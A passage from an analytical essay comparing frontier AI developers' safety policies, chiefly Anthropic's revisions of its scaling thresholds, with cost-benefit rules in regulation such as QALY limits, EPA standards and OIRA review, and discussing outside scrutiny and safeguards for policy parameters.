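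Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have thought these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the removal may have nothing to do with measurement.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is evidence against the prediction. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but kept it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Lacking a decisive measurement, the company used judgement rather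 than treating the risk as absent. By then, crossing the threshold had milder consequences than it would have had under the old pledge.

### Prohibitions from outside

People who keep losing under a calculation may ask a legislature or court for a rule that the calculation cannot override. Congress barred Medicare from using cost-per-QALY thresholds, and the Clean Air Act keeps costs out of national air quality limits. These American cases strongly support the prediction, but the British Parliament has not similarly restricted QALYs. American judges have also demanded more calculation, rejecting the asbestos ban and the rule on company boards because the agencies had done too little.

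Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, whatever their benefits. The act was passed before anyone had deployed an aggregated specification for a frontier model, so it shows that legislators want such limits, but not that aggregation prompts legislators to impose them.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models whose risks they judge unacceptable. Such a veto would not depend on the developer's own calculation, though officials would still have to decide what is unacceptable. Legislators can also remove prohibitions. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, saying that it would override much of state law and seemed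 designed to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems.

### Weaknesses of the analogy

The famous disputes are a biased sample. OIRA reviewed 600 rules in 2006, and very few rules from any year became famous. Suppose agencies chose 1,000 parameters, protesters attacked ten and officials dropped eight of those. Someone who studied only the disputes would conclude that parameters rarely survive, although 99.2 percent did. The cases are therefore better evidence of what happens after people object than of how often they object, and a specification for a firewall might never attract a protest.

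For harms that are hard to measure, the bias is in the opposite direction. The famous cases probably understate how often analysts leave these harms out, because an omission that nobody notices causes no dispute to study.

Designers may also use hard constraints instead of weighted sums. A specification that forbids an outcome need not say how many people's convenience would outweigh it, so it avoids many of the disputed weights. But somebody still has to define the outcome and choose its permitted probability, and those choices can also be disputed. For example, EPA sets air quality limits without weighing costs, yet opponents have repeatedly sued over them.

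*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe. Designers must make two values comparable before they can trade one against the other, and the paper calls this political because the people affected differ in interests and power. It recommends that developers treat dissent as a sign that the specification may need changing. A hard constraint avoids a numerical exchange rate, but it still determines which harm takes priority.

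Developers may not adopt formal rules at all. In 2024 Anthropic dropped predefined tests and a sixfold safety margin from its policy. In 2026 it replaced lists of future safeguards, which it had found "overly rigid", with a requirement for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Bengio and colleagues still list practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of some risks, and clear red lines for loss of control, as research priorities. If other developers follow Anthropic, lessons about formulas may apply mainly to narrow systems such as the grid controller.

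AI rules also change faster. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research three times between February and July 2026, whereas NICE left its standard limit alone for more than 20 years. Quick revision helps when a number is wrong, but it also lets a developer loosen a limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by a security standard, eight days before activating the standard. It argued plausibly that rushed tests are worse in the first case, and that few employees could steal a model in the second. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a change corrects a mistake or merely suits the developer.

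### Safeguards for the parameters

EPA and NICE publish the main weights they use, which lets opponents find and attack them, but publication does not ensure that anyone reads them. Anthropic's pledge to pause had a public exception for reckless rivals from 2023, yet many people thought the pledge was binding. The company now publishes a list of changes with each version, but comparisons like Williams and Freund's depend on someone checking the old text against the new.

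Reporting results under more than one set of weights shows readers when the choice of weights matters, as with OMB's pair of discount rates and the American practice of reporting equal-value life years beside QALYs. An official can still pick the total she prefers. Designers of a specification could run several aggregation rules before deployment and refer only the cases where the results differ to a public panel. In the grid example, the sum, the product and the lowest score each led to a different reserve, so the panel would have to decide. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a deployed system.

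**Scheduled review.** OMB promised in a 2023 circular to update discount rates every three years, but President Trump revoked the circular before the first update. The Department of Transportation's routine adjustments to the value of a statistical life have lasted longer, perhaps because they follow a formula. Anthropic now promises to report on its risks every three to six months and sets dated safety goals.

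One of Anthropic's goals was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. Anyone can check that the goal did not change, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether it was met.

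None of these bodies has made a named official answerable for each parameter, so that idea remains untested. NICE and the health department each treated the price limit as the other's responsibility until ministers took the power to set it. Members of the House of Lords now know whom to question, though they have not yet got full answers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the whole policy and answers for it, and staff can report that officer's conduct to a board member.

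**Reasons for overrides.** Judges have enforced the requirement to give reasons by sending rules back when agencies explained their decisions badly. Anthropic must now explain in its risk reports why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

METR's review of the August report was an early test of outside scrutiny. METR could publish its disagreement, although Anthropic could redact confidential material and, according to thezvi, removed the analysis of what might slow AI research. Five days later the company announced that it had met the threshold. The review may not have caused this, since an earlier filing had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR can criticise the company's reasoning in public, but unlike a court reviewing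 an agency's rule, it cannot make Anthropic reconsider.
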